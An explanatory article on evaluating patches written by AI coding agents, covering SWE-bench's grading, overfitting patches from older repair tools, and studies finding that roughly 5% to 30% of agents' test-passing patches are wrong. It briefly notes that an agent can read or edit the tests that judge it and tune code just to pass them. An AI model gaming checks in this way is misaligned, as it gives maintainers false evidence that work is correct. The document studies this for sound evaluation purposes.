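# Passing Tests and Correct Code: Accepting Patches Written by Coding Agents

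## What a passing test run shows about a patch

A coding agent is an AI system that reads and edits a software project's files and runs commands to carry out a request, such as fixing a reported bug. It produces a patch, a set of changes to the program's files. A volunteer, team or company then has to decide whether to accept it, and the easiest evidence to get is usually a run of the project's tests. If that run settled whether the patch was correct, nobody would need to read the code or find out how the agent arrived at it. How much the run shows depends on what a test is.

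Software projects keep their files, and the history of changes to them, in a repository. People report faults and request features in issues, which are numbered entries on a site such as GitHub. To change the program, someone submits a pull request, which is a patch with a request to merge it. A maintainer, someone with the authority to merge, can read the patch as a diff, a line-by-line listing that marks removed lines with a minus sign and added lines with a plus sign. Most sizable projects also have a test suite, a collection of small programs that test the main one, and many run the whole suite automatically on every pull request.

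### One input and one way of judging the output

A test runs some part of the program on an input and checks what comes out. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026), a review of 83 studies, divides a test into four parts: the input, the program, the output, and the oracle, which is whatever decides if the output is right. In its example, a function that reports whether a year is a leap year is given 1900 and returns "false". To judge that answer, the oracle needs a source for the fact that 1900 was not a leap year, and for most real programs such facts take a lot of effort to work out in advance.

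Mughal and Bilal ask what a person would cite to defend each test oracle's verdict. This could be a written specification or a second program that does the same job. It could also be the code's current behaviour, in which case the test catches later changes but passes any bug that was already there.

Take a function that works out how many pages a list needs, given the total number of items and the number that fit on a page:

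```python
def paginate(total, size):
    return total // size + 1
```

The `//` operator divides and drops the remainder, so `11 // 5` is 2. Eleven items at five to a page need three pages, and the function correctly returns 2 + 1 = 3. Ten items fill exactly two pages, but the function returns 10 // 5 + 1 = 3, so the user gets an empty last page. Suppose someone reports this bug and the project has two tests, which require `paginate(10, 5)` to equal 2 and `paginate(11, 5)` to equal 3. Anyone can confirm both expected values by counting the pages, but each test covers only one pair of numbers.

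### Fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests

The first test, called a fail-to-pass test, fails on the unpatched program and passes once the bug is fixed. Passing it is the evidence that a patch did something about the reported bug. The second test passes before the patch and must still pass afterward. Developers call it a regression test, and benchmarks for coding agents call it a pass-to-pass test.

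A receiver needs both kinds of test. If an agent deletes the `+ 1`, `paginate(10, 5)` returns 2 and the fail-to-pass test passes. But `paginate(11, 5)` now also returns 2, so the eleventh item appears on no page and the pass-to-pass test fails.

SWE-bench, the benchmark behind much of the research on coding agents, uses this pair as its rule for marking an issue solved. To build it, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) started from about 90,000 pull requests to 12 popular Python projects and kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue, and that changed the project's test files. They split each one into its tests and its fix, and the human-written fix became the reference patch. They then ran the tests with and without the fix and kept only the cases in which at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

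The agent receives the text of the issue and the repository as it was before the fix. It does not see the tests. To grade its patch, the evaluation software

1. resets the repository to its state before the fix and installs the program,
2. adds the tests from the original pull request,
3. applies the agent's patch,
4. runs the tests and reads the log.

The task counts as solved only if every fail-to-pass test and every pass-to-pass test appears in the log as passed. A test missing from the log counts as failed. There is no partial credit. As *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) restates the protocol, a half-finished fix, a fix that breaks something else and a failure to produce any valid patch all count as unsuccessful.

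The standard is strict because every test must pass, but often very few of those tests bear on the reported problem. Jimenez and colleagues report that the median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests, so a single test typically provides all the direct evidence that the agent dealt with the issue.

There might also have been more than 51. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) point out in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* that SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, so it can miss a patch that breaks a part of the program tested by other files. When they ran all the test files, an average of 7.8% of the previously passing patches failed.

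A well-matched fail-to-pass test can still be very narrow. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), which announced a subset of 500 tasks screened by professional developers, gives one task as a good example. A function in SymPy, a Python library for algebra, crashed on the text `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The original fix added a test line that checks whether the function returns the right expression for that text. An annotator correctly judged that any valid solution would pass the test and gave it the best possible mark. But a patch that handled this one expression as a special case would also pass the new line.

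### Plausible, correct and overfitting patches

Here are two patches to `paginate`. The first replaces the body of the function with a standard formula:

```python
return (total + size - 1) // size
```

The second adds a condition:

```python
if total % 5 == 0:          # total is a multiple of 5
    return total // size
return total // size + 1
```

Both patches pass both tests. For ten items, the first patch's formula gives (10 + 5 − 1) // 5 = 14 // 5 = 2, and for eleven it gives 15 // 5 = 3. The second patch returns 10 // 5 = 2 for ten items because 10 is a multiple of 5, and 11 // 5 + 1 = 3 for eleven because 11 is not. A receiver who looks only at the test results has no reason to prefer one patch over the other.

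Nine items at three to a page need three pages. The formula gives 11 // 3 = 3. The second patch returns 9 // 3 + 1 = 4, because 9 is not a multiple of 5.

Let the total be q × size + r, where the remainder r is from 0 to size − 1. The correct page count is q when r is 0 and q + 1 otherwise. The original code always returned q + 1, so it was wrong exactly when the page size divided the total. The formula adds size − 1 to the total, divides by size and rounds down. If r is 0, the sum falls short of the next multiple of the page size, so the result is q. If r is at least 1, the sum is (q + 1) × size + (r − 1), so the result is q + 1. The formula is therefore correct for every positive total and page size.

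The second patch checks whether the total is divisible by 5 instead of by the page size. Both tests use a page size of 5, where the two checks are equivalent and the patch is correct for every positive total. A thousand more tests with that page size would also pass without revealing the mistake.

| Items, page size | Right answer | Original code | Second patch | Formula | In the tests? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
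| 10, 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | yes |
| 11, 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | yes |
| 9, 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | no |
| 15, 10 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | no |

Researchers in automated program repair, a field that predates coding agents, have names for these cases. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, call a patch plausible if it produces correct outputs for all the inputs in the test suite, and they analyze correctness separately. Both patches to `paginate` are plausible. A correct patch does what people intended on all relevant inputs and breaks nothing else. An overfitting patch is plausible but not correct. Smith, Barr and colleagues, in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, took the term "overfitting" from machine learning, where a model overfits if it does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. They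 therefore checked patches against held-out tests that had not been used to produce them.

*ComPass* (Zhang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) requires a correct patch to be semantically equivalent to the developer's intended fix. Read strictly, that is a harder standard than the one above. Two fixes for `paginate` could behave differently when given a negative number of items, and both would be fine because no caller will ever supply one. The papers agree, however, that passing tests does not show a patch is correct. *Smart Contract Repair* (2019) notes that a patch generated from one test suite can still fail a test outside that suite, and that a person has to check it by hand.

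*Alleviating Patch Overfitting with Automatic Test Generation* (Yu, Martinez and colleagues, 2018) names two ways a plausible patch can be wrong, and the last two rows of the table show one of each. The case of nine items at three to a page was wrong before the patch and still is, which the paper calls incomplete fixing. Fifteen items at ten to a page used to give the right answer, 2. Because 15 is a multiple of 5, the second patch returns 15 // 10 = 1, and the last five items are no longer shown. The paper calls this regression introduction, and here it does more harm than the bug the user reported, which only added a blank page. Fail-to-pass tests guard against incomplete fixing and pass-to-pass tests against regressions, but only on the inputs they contain.

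The second patch to `paginate` is contrived, and a capable agent would be unlikely to write anything so crude, but real patches can also pass their tests and be wrong. Wang and colleagues describe one from SymPy. When the user had switched off automatic evaluation, creating a point with ordinary coordinates failed with the error "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted". With evaluation off, the function that extracts a number's imaginary part returned something that Python treats as true, whatever the input. The reference patch changes the check to test whether the imaginary part is zero. The patch from CodeStory, a coding agent, skips the check when evaluation is off. This fixes the reported crash and passes the benchmark's tests, but SymPy now also accepts points with imaginary coordinates when evaluation is off, which it used to refuse.

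### The patch, its behaviour and the record of work

A passing test run shows how a patch behaves only on a sample of inputs, which somebody chose earlier and for other reasons. A receiver who wants more evidence can examine the patch itself, its behaviour when run, or the log of the agent's messages, commands and outputs, which research papers call the trajectory.

How much each of these reveals depends on the patch. The diff of the second `paginate` patch contains a bare 5 where the page size belongs, and a reader who knows that page sizes vary will spot it in seconds. The SymPy diff is also short, but Wang and colleagues had to read the definitions of two other functions before they could tell whether it was right. Running the program on a new input exposes either mistake at once, but someone has to think of the right input. For `paginate`, almost any page size other than 5 will produce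 an error within a few tries. To think of testing SymPy with a point that has imaginary coordinates, a tester has to guess that the patch disabled the safety check.

The record of the agent's work is evidence about where the patch came from. It might show that the agent read the two tests and looked for a condition that satisfied them, or that it tried several page sizes and dropped a better version. It might also show that the agent changed a test file, which matters because in everyday use, unlike on SWE-bench, the agent can normally read, run and edit the tests used to judge its patch. The record doesn't affect what the program computes, and `paginate(9, 3)` returns 4 under the second patch however sensible the agent's notes look. But a receiver can use the record to judge how strong the evidence from a pass is, since passing two tests that the agent never saw is stronger evidence than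 passing the same two tests after the agent has adjusted its code to pass them.

### Zero items

The tests for `paginate` don't cover an empty list. The original code returned 0 // 5 + 1 = 1 page. The formula gives (0 + 5 − 1) // 5 = 4 // 5 = 0, and the second patch also gives 0. So both patches changed the result for an empty list, and both tests still pass.

The formula is correct for every positive total, but whether it should return 0 for a total of 0 depends on what the function is for. A printed catalogue with no products needs no pages. A search screen probably needs one page to display "no results", and code that asks for page 1 of 0 may well crash. A third patch, `max(1, (total + size - 1) // size)`, would suit the search screen, and it passes both tests too.

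Engineers may never have agreed on what the correct behavior is. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) notes that one engineer's oracle, or standard for correct behavior, may differ from another's. It suggests that, for practical purposes, the author of the pull request, "the person (or machine)", should decide whether a test signal is acceptable. This is a reasonable shortcut when the author is human. When the author is a coding agent, the decision is left to the system whose work the receiver is trying to assess.

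Adding a test for the empty list closes the gap, but that test will then fail any patch that settled the open question the other way. This has happened on SWE-bench. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) cites an issue in Django, a Python web framework, about a date-entry widget that crashed when it received an enormous year, month or day. The issue didn't specify what the widget should return instead, but the test accepts only the string "0-0-0". When a date is invalid in some other way, the widget hands back what the user entered. A patch that did the same here would prevent the crash, but the test would reject it. OpenAI found a more extreme case in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. The issue was that a function ignored one of its arguments, but the test required a deprecation warning with particular wording, which the developers had settled on in a discussion that the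 agent could not see.

So a test suite can pass a wrong patch (a false acceptance) or fail a right one (a false rejection). For `paginate`, a test that expects 0 pages would reject the patch that suits the search screen, and a test that expects 1 would reject the standard formula. Someone has to choose the number before writing the test, and the cases with ten and eleven items don't help them choose.

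## What automated program repair found about wrong patches that pass

Many automated program repair tools accepted any patch that passed the tests. When researchers checked those patches by other means, most were wrong. The tools were far cruder than today's agents, so their error rates no longer apply, but some of the causes of those errors remain.

### Generate and validate

Many repair tools of the 2010s follow a scheme called generate-and-validate. The user supplies a program and a test suite in which at least one test fails. The tool then

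1. locates suspicious code, by recording which statements run during which tests and ranking highest those that run in failing tests and seldom in passing ones,
2. generates candidate patches by editing those statements,
3. runs the tests on each candidate and keeps the ones that pass them all.

The tool knows nothing about the bug except that a test fails.

The tools differ mostly in the second step. GenProg, as Smith and colleagues describe it, deletes code or copies it from elsewhere in the same program, on the theory that a program with a mistake in one place often handles the same thing correctly in another. It starts from a batch of random edits, scores each by the tests it passes, and recombines the better ones until a candidate passes every test or time runs out. RSRepair tries single random edits. *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (Long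 and Rinard, 2016) describes the authors' tool SPR, which works from templates such as adding a condition to an `if` statement. Its basic conditions compare a variable with a constant taken from values that occurred while the failing tests ran.

The failing test for `paginate` has ten items, so SPR's recipe produces the condition `total == 10`, which is true in that test and false in the passing one. A patch that drops the `+ 1` when that condition holds passes both tests, but fifteen items at five to a page still get a fourth, empty page.

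### Passing patches that delete features

GenProg's developers reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 bugs in large C programs, and the developers of RSRepair and AE reported similar successes on bugs from the same set. Qi and colleagues obtained the patches, applied them, reran the tests and compared the outputs with the correct ones. They then analyzed each patch that actually passed.

| Tool | Patches examined | Pass the tests | Correct | Passing patches equivalent to one deletion |
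|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 414 | 110 | 5 | 104 |
| RSRepair | 120 | 44 | 4 | 37 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 3 | 22 |

Most of the patches did not even produce the right outputs on the tests they were recorded as passing, because the scripts that ran the tests were flawed. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of 78 scripts checked only that the program finished with exit code 0, the conventional signal for "no error", and did not check the image. For PHP, the evaluation software used the patched PHP interpreter to run the script that checked the patch, so a patch that crashed the interpreter could also crash the script, in which case the software recorded a pass.

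Among the patches that passed, 105 of 110 from GenProg (95%), 40 of 44 from RSRepair (91%) and 24 of 27 from AE (89%) were wrong. Later papers often give a higher range. *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (Ye, Martinez and Monperrus, 2019), for example, cites Qi and colleagues for overfitting rates of 92% to 98%. Those figures seem to be the share of bugs for which a tool produced no correct patch (22 of 24 for RSRepair and 103 of 105 for GenProg). That count includes bugs for which the tool found no passing patch, so no wrong patch passed the tests in those cases.

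The last column of the table shows why so many wrong patches passed. Typically, the only test that used a feature was the one that hit the bug, so deleting the feature made the failure go away. One libtiff bug was a faulty check for integer overflow. The tools removed the check, which reopened a security hole that let a remote attacker run their own code. A patch for the compression program gzip left it unable to decompress ordinary files.

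Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a tool that only removes functionality, by forcing a branch to go one way, inserting an early `return`, or deleting a statement. Kali found passing patches for 27 of the 105 bugs and correct ones for 3, since removing code is sometimes the right fix. These results matched AE's and beat those of the other two tools, so the more elaborate searches did no better than removing functionality.

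Stronger tests did not help GenProg find correct patches. Qi and colleagues repaired the scripts, added tests that exposed each wrong patch, and reran the tool on the same bugs. It produced 13 new patches, all wrong. After they added two more tests to catch those, it produced none. The stronger tests stopped the false acceptances, but GenProg could generate hardly any correct patches.

### Judging patches on a second set of tests

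Judging whether a patch is correct by reading it takes expertise, and people can disagree about the answer. Smith and colleagues used a second test suite instead. They collected 998 buggy versions of six small C programs that students had submitted in an introductory programming course. The instructor's versions were 13 to 24 lines long. The instructor had written one test suite from the assignment requirements. The researchers generated the other from the instructor's solution, mostly with KLEE, a tool that looks for inputs that exercise every branch of a program.

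They used GenProg and RSRepair (then called TrpAutoRepair) to repair programs with all or a random part of the instructor's tests, and then ran the generated suite on the repaired programs. Every patch passed all the tests its tool had used, but the median patch from each tool passed 75% of the held-out tests.

The tools did worst on programs that already passed most of their tests. On these programs, RSRepair's patches tended to break more held-out tests than they fixed, and GenProg's brought no substantial improvement. A mature project with one failing test is in the same state, and that is where a receiver would most want help. The students also overfit when they fixed their own programs, and the tools did no worse than the students.

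Le, Thung and colleagues (2018), in *Overfitting in semantics-based automated program repair*, ran a similar experiment on tools that construct edits rather than guess at them. These tools work out which values a suspicious expression would need for the tests to pass, then build an expression that produces those values. The researchers used student programs from the same collection and entries from a programming contest, where contestants could see one set of tests and the organizers kept another hidden. They called a patch overfitting if it failed any held-out test.

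Ye and colleagues also summarized this study later, reporting that 73% to 81% of patches overfit. Those figures match the averages over the four tool variants, 73% on the contest programs and 81% on the student programs, but the individual rates vary widely. For Angelix, the main tool, 44 of 81 contest patches (54%) overfit. For SemFix, its predecessor, 86 of 99 patches to student programs did (87%, though the paper's text gives 90%).

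These percentages don't measure the same thing as the 75% in Smith and colleagues' study, which is the share of tests that a typical patch passed. Le and colleagues would count a patch that passed three quarters of the held-out tests as overfitting.

The two studies also differ on how much extra tests help. Smith and colleagues found that patches got better as the tools used more of the instructor's tests. Le and colleagues saw much less effect. On the student programs, Angelix's overfitting rate was 84% with a quarter of the tests and 78% with three quarters.

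### How many wrong patches pass for each correct one

A repair tool usually returns the first patch that passes the tests, so its output doesn't show how many others would have passed too. To count them, Long and Rinard ran SPR and a sister tool, Prophet, on 69 real bugs in eight open-source programs. They used 16 configurations that varied how many statements the tools could edit and what kinds of edit they could make. For 45 of the bugs, no configuration could generate a correct patch. For the other 24, they let each run continue for up to 12 hours and collected every patch that passed.

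Long and Rinard report PHP separately because its test suite is much larger, with 8,471 tests. The other projects' suites have between 12 and 773. With its basic settings, Prophet found 2,564 passing patches for the 11 bugs outside PHP, and 7 of those were correct, or about 1 in 366. For the 13 PHP bugs it found 285, of which 18 were correct, or about 1 in 16. Long and Rinard attribute the difference to PHP's tests. Eight projects are too few to rule out other explanations, but for three PHP bugs every patch that passed was correct.

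With odds like 1 in 366, one would expect Prophet to return rubbish. Yet its first passing patch was correct for 15 of the 19 bugs that it could fix correctly with its basic settings. Prophet had learned from past human fixes what correct patches tend to look like, and it tried the likeliest ones first. SPR, which orders its candidates by hand-written rules, managed 11 of 19. So how often an accepted patch is wrong depends on the tests and also on what proposes the patches. (For a bug with no correct patch within reach, of course, whatever passes is wrong, however good the ordering.)

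Prophet fixed fewer bugs correctly when it searched a larger set of possible patches. The largest search space contained correct patches for 24 bugs instead of 19, but the first passing patch Prophet found was correct for only 6 bugs instead of 15. It ran out of time more often, and more wrong patches passed the tests before it reached a correct one. Asking a coding agent for many attempts and keeping the first that passes carries a similar risk, which a later section quantifies.

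### Sorting correct patches from overfitting ones

Once researchers knew that passing the tests was not enough, they needed another way to label patches. For years they mostly compared each patch by hand with a human developer's fix, and called it correct if it was identical or looked equivalent. Ye and colleagues describe a case in which three repair tools produced the same patch for a bug in a Java charting library. The first tool's team had labelled it correct, the second's overfitting, and the third's unknown. A panel of outside programmers then called it overfitting. After an exchange of emails, the second and third teams agreed that it was correct. In most such studies, the people labelling the patches had also built the tool, which gave them a reason to be generous.

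Ye and colleagues automated the comparison by generating tests from the human-fixed program, recording whatever it did as the expected result, and running the tests on the tools' patches. They counted any difference as overfitting. On 638 patches from 14 tools, nearly 4.5 million tests caught 274 of the 381 patches that people had labelled overfitting, or 72%, and wrongly rejected 6 of the 257 correct ones. The tests also exposed 10 patches that the tools' authors had mislabelled as correct. Three of the six wrong rejections occurred because the human fix was imperfect or included an optimization.

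Both methods depend on a reference patch, which a receiver doesn't have, since anyone who had one would merge it instead of the agent's. Smith and colleagues' generated tests also came from a known correct solution. Without such a solution, a receiver can generate tests from the unpatched program, but these catch only regressions.

Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying Patch Correctness in Test-Based Program Repair*, tried to judge patches without a reference patch. They reasoned that a correct patch should leave the execution of passing tests mostly unchanged and change the execution of failing ones. Their system generates new inputs, runs them on the buggy program, and labels each as probably passing or probably failing, according to which existing tests its run resembles. Then it compares the statements that execute before and after the patch. One patch in their data made the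 `draw` method of the charting library return immediately. All the tests passed because they checked only that nothing crashed, but a test that used to draw a chart now skipped the whole method, which showed that the patch was wrong.

On 139 patches from five repair tools, the system rejected 56.3% of the wrong ones and none of the correct ones. It needs only the old program, the tests and the patch, all of which the receiver of a patch has. But it assumes that a good patch changes the execution of the tests only slightly. An agent that tidies up a function while fixing it changes the execution path of every test that runs it, and an agent asked for a new feature is supposed to change behavior. The system can also have too little to compare, as with `paginate`, where the buggy code and the correct formula both run a single `return` statement for every input.

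The most recent approach is to train a classifier. ComPass, by Zhang and colleagues, starts from BERT, a language model, and trains it on pieces of code that look different but do the same thing, such as a `for` loop rewritten as a `while` loop. The model is then trained on 2,274 patches, labelled correct or overfitting, that more than 30 repair tools produced for a benchmark of Java bugs. It classifies 88% of patches correctly.

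A receiver can run a classifier like this on a patch without a reference fix. The standard for correctness still depends on one, though, because Zhang and colleagues define a correct patch as one equivalent to the developer's fix. The receiver would also be assuming that an agent's mistakes in their project resemble those that older tools made in one set of Java projects. Zhang and colleagues propose using ComPass to filter patches before a person inspects the rest.

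### What carries over to coding agents

Tests are still as incomplete as they were in the earlier repair research. Most of the bugs that Qi and colleagues studied had a single failing test, and so does the median SWE-bench task. Patches are also still selected because they pass. An agent that edits the code and reruns the tests until they pass is doing generate-and-validate, and so is a person who asks for five patches and keeps one that passes. The patch has already passed these tests when the receiver gets it, so running them again adds almost no evidence that it is correct.

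Unlike coding agents, GenProg edited code at random, with no representation of what the program was for. A coding agent can read the bug report and the surrounding code, and its model has learned from a vast amount of human programming, so it is more like Prophet than GenProg. A figure such as 95% therefore can't serve as an estimate for agents. The next section covers their measured error rates.

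Some of these mistakes still resemble those in coding agents' patches. In several of the bugs that Qi and colleagues examined, a safety check went off when it shouldn't have. The tests included a case like this but none where the check was needed, and the tools removed the check. CodeStory's SymPy patch made a narrower version of the same mistake by skipping the check for imaginary coordinates whenever evaluation was off. It also passed because no test covered a case where the skipped check was needed.

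### What a wrong patch reveals about the tests

A wrong patch that passes shows a gap in the test suite. If deleting an overflow check breaks no test, then no test depends on the check, and developers know where to add a test. Qi and colleagues found or wrote a test to expose each wrong patch they analyzed.

Such patches can also help locate the bug. Of the 24 wrong patches from Kali that passed the tests, Qi and colleagues classified 13 as changing the same line as the developer's fix. They suggest giving developers deletion patches as clues to a bug, even though nobody should merge them.

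A new test that requires `paginate(9, 3)` to equal 3 rejects the patch that checks for multiples of 5, and it will reject any later patch that makes the same mistake.

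## How often tests misjudge patches written by coding agents

To count the wrong patches that pass their tests, researchers need a second way to judge them. Most of these studies of coding agents use SWE-bench Verified, a screened set of 500 tasks, each with a reference patch for comparison. Their estimates of false acceptance range from 1% to 28%, and much of the spread comes from differences in which patches they counted.

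### Comparing each patch with the reference

Wang and colleagues studied 877 patches that had passed on SWE-bench Verified: 311 from CodeStory, 301 from LearnByInteract and 265 from OpenHands, an open-source agent. OpenHands ran on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so these results describe fairly old agents.

The 7.8% of patches that failed when the researchers ran every test file are the easy cases, because anyone who receives such a patch can find the failure by running the whole suite. In one, the task was to make Django encode visitors' session data in an older format when a certain setting was on. CodeStory's patch did this in a way that didn't match Django's existing function for decoding that format, so a test of that function failed. SWE-bench missed the failure because that test is in a file the original pull request didn't change.

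To find wrong patches that pass even the full suite, Wang and colleagues built PatchDiff. It searches for a test that gives one result with the agent's patch and another with the reference patch. Unless the two patches are identical, PatchDiff

1. runs the project's tests with each patch applied and records which functions lead to the changed code,
2. picks up to ten functions that the tests call directly, starting with those closest to the change,
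3. gives a language model, GPT-4o mini, both patches and the surrounding code, and asks for a test that passes with one patch and fails with the other,
4. runs each candidate test 20 times per patch and keeps it only if it always passes with one patch and fails at least once with the other.

Their main example is the SymPy patch described earlier, which made the library accept points with imaginary coordinates (task sympy-22714 in the benchmark). The reference patch repairs the faulty check, while CodeStory's patch leaves the check unchanged and puts it under `if evaluate:`, so it doesn't run when automatic evaluation is off.

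The user who reported the bug had tried coordinates 1 and 2, and both patches handle those. PatchDiff's test creates `Point2D(I, 1, evaluate=False)`, where `I` is the imaginary unit. SymPy raises the error with the reference patch but creates the point with CodeStory's patch. Someone comparing the two diffs has to look up what two other functions do before they can judge the patch, but with this test they only have to know that SymPy shouldn't accept the point. The project can also keep the test to catch later patches that make the same mistake.

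PatchDiff found a distinguishing test for 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%), with rates of 27% to 32% across the three agents. Of those 260 patches, 215 had passed every test in the project. Wang and colleagues also tried two general-purpose test generators on the 133 patches that ran on a recent enough version of Python. PatchDiff found differences for 56 of these patches, while the two generators found none, partly because they often failed to produce any tests.

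### Different from the reference, but not always wrong

The receiver can use a difference in behavior to see where to look, but someone still has to decide which behavior is right. Wang and colleagues examined 77 of the 260 patches by hand. They judged 22 (28.6%) certainly wrong and 4 certainly correct, and could not decide about the other 51.

Half of the 22 wrong patches, including the SymPy one, solved the reported problem but broke something else. Six solved it only for some inputs. For example, a clustering function in scikit-learn crashed when the user set one of its options to a fraction between 0 and 1. After LearnByInteract's patch, it still failed for some fractions, with a different error. Three patches made a harmful change unrelated to the issue, and two contained coding errors, such as using an error type that the program hadn't defined. In 8 of the 22, the mistake was in something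 extra that the reference patch doesn't do.

The four correct patches differed from the reference for harmless reasons. In two cases, the reference patch included a change the issue didn't call for. In the other two, PatchDiff's test used an input the program was never meant to handle.

The undecided patches were by far the largest group. One of them fixed a bug in Matplotlib, a plotting library, where saving a figure with Python's `pickle` module caused a crash because `pickle` can't save the figure's canvas. CodeStory's patch leaves the canvas out, so a figure loaded from the saved copy has no canvas. With the reference patch, the loaded figure looks up its canvas when it is needed. Wang and colleagues point out that leaving out an object that can't be saved is common practice. The issue only described the crash as the thing to fix, and didn't specify whether a loaded figure should still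 have its canvas.

Applying the sample's rate of wrong patches to all 260 patches where PatchDiff found a difference gives about 74 wrong patches. Another 23 failed the full test suite although PatchDiff found no difference. The total is about 97 of the 877 passing patches, or 11%. This estimate counts every undecided patch as acceptable. If they were all wrong, the figure would be 31%, and PatchDiff may also have missed some wrong patches.

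The numbers are a little better for a receiver who already runs the full suite, because only 11 of the 22 wrong patches in the sample had passed it. Scaling up in the same way gives about 37 certainly wrong patches among the 809 that pass every test, or 5%. Counting the undecided patches as wrong would raise that to 26%. Both figures come from a sample of 77 patches from three agents, so a difference of a percentage point or two is not meaningful.

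### Stronger tests for the whole leaderboard

Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) covered many more agents in *UTBoost* by adding tests to the benchmark. They gave GPT-4o the issue, the original tests and the project's files, and had it write new tests and decide where they belonged. They ran these tests on the reference patch and on every agent patch that had passed the original tests, and two of the researchers reviewed each case where the results differed.

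One task, from the statistical graphics library seaborn, was to make a curve-fitting function handle missing data. The original test has missing values in both the x and y columns. A patch from an IBM agent drops the missing values from each column separately and raises an error if the columns then differ in length. It passes the original test but fails the new one, where only the x column has a missing value.

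The new tests exposed weak tests in 26 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Agents had submitted 584 passing patches for those tasks, and 92 of them (15.7%) were wrong. On SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of the original benchmark, the new tests exposed weak tests in 23 tasks, and 170 of the 599 passing patches for those tasks (28.4%) were wrong. The agents came from the December 2024 leaderboards, 45 from Verified and 44 from Lite, and the strongest used models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

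The 28.4% figure overstates the chance that a passing patch is wrong, because the 599 patches are only those for tasks where Yu and colleagues had already found a wrong patch. Including the passing patches for the other 277 tasks in Lite would lower the rate a lot. The top of the Verified leaderboard gives a better sense of the overall effect. Amazon's agent went from solving 55.0% of tasks to 53.6%.

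Part of that small drop came from mistakes in reading test logs, not from weak tests. SWE-bench reads the names of passed tests from a log, and its code sometimes mistook a line of a test's description for the test's name. In one Django task, the list of tests that had to pass included one called "Regression for #9362". Correcting such mistakes changed the records for 271 of the 500 tasks in Verified and showed that 79 patches marked as passing should have failed. A project has the same problem if its test script reports success without checking the result, as happened with libtiff in the repair research.

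Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, tried much harder to find faults in the patches. They collected the 11,041 passing patches of the top 30 agents on the Verified leaderboard at the end of 2025. UTBoost's tests rejected 105 of these (1%), while the SWE-ABS tests rejected 2,184 of the same patches (19.8%). The number of wrong patches a study reports therefore depends heavily on how hard the researchers look for them.

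GPT-5 wrote the tests in two stages. In the first, it was given the issue, the reference patch and the original tests, and it wrote tests for lines of code that the change affects. In the second, it wrote deliberately wrong patches that still passed the existing tests, and then wrote tests to catch them. In one task, the fix had to accept the word "NO", which marks a missing value in data files, in any mix of upper and lower case. One of the wrong patches accepted only "NO" and "no" and passed the existing tests, so the new tests needed to include "No".

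On average an agent's score fell by 14.56 points. The top agent, ByteDance's TRAE, fell from 78.8% to 62.2% and dropped to fifth place. (The points are shares of all 500 tasks, while 19.8% is a share of the patches that had passed, which is why the two figures differ.)

### Tests that are too strict

GPT-5 had seen the reference patch when it wrote the tests, and some of them checked for details that only that patch had. In one task, the testing tool pytest crashed when it displayed certain parameters. The reference patch fixed the crash and also cut the displayed text to 42 characters, a limit that wasn't in the issue. One of GPT-5's tests required the output to fit that limit, so it failed any patch that fixed the crash but showed more text.

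Yu and colleagues' process included a step to remove over-strict tests, but when they inspected all 500 tasks by hand, they still found such tests in 53 of them. They rewrote those tests before calculating their main figures. Without those 53 tasks, the tests reject 1,683 patches, or 15.2%, and the average drop is 11.22 points. Nearly a quarter of the rejections in the main figures therefore come from tasks whose tests had already needed correction.

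They describe 53 out of 500 as a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but this is a share of tasks and doesn't measure how many correct patches the tests would reject. They read 100 of the 2,184 rejected patches, but only to sort them by type of mistake, and attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes. The only evidence that the other rejected patches are wrong is that they failed the tests.

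Some of those tests check debatable requirements. In a Django task, the agent had to pass a database password to another program through an environment variable, which must be text. The reference patch converts the password to text first. Twenty-five patches skipped the conversion and failed the new test, which uses a whole number as the password. They are wrong only if Django means to support passwords that aren't text, which the issue, as Yu and colleagues summarize it, doesn't mention. Wang and colleagues might well have put these patches in their undecided group, but SWE-ABS has no such group and counts every rejected patch as an error.

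The drop in score also depends on which model writes the tests. On 50 randomly chosen tasks, tests from GPT-5 lowered the average score by 19.4 points, and tests from GLM-4.7, an open-source model, lowered it by 15.9. Given these results, a fair estimate is that 15% to 20% of these agents' passing patches fail a stricter check. That is within the 11% to 31% range that Wang and colleagues' sample allows, though the two studies tested different agents.

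Among the top 30 agents, the share of passing patches that the tests rejected ranged from about 14% to 26%. The GPT-4o row in the table below comes from a separate list of models that all worked in the same simple agent. On that list, the share reached 34% for GPT-5 nano, a small model. The last column shows this share, calculated as each agent's drop in score divided by its original score.

| Agent | Model | Solved, original tests | Solved, SWE-ABS tests | Passing patches rejected |
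|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar Foundation Agent | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 75.0% | 64.2% | 14% |
| mini-SWE-agent | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 70.6% | 54.4% | 23% |
| OpenHands | GPT-5 | 71.8% | 61.2% | 15% |
| Prometheus v1.2 | GPT-5 | 71.2% | 56.0% | 21% |
| TRAE | Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | 62.2% | 21% |
| mini-SWE-agent | GPT-4o | 23.2% | 16.8% | 28% |

The same model can have quite different rates in different agents. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's passing patches failed the stronger tests 14% of the time in one agent and 23% in another. GPT-4o solved far fewer tasks than the newer models, but its passing patches were only somewhat more likely to be wrong. The newest model in the data is GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and the rates for later models could differ.

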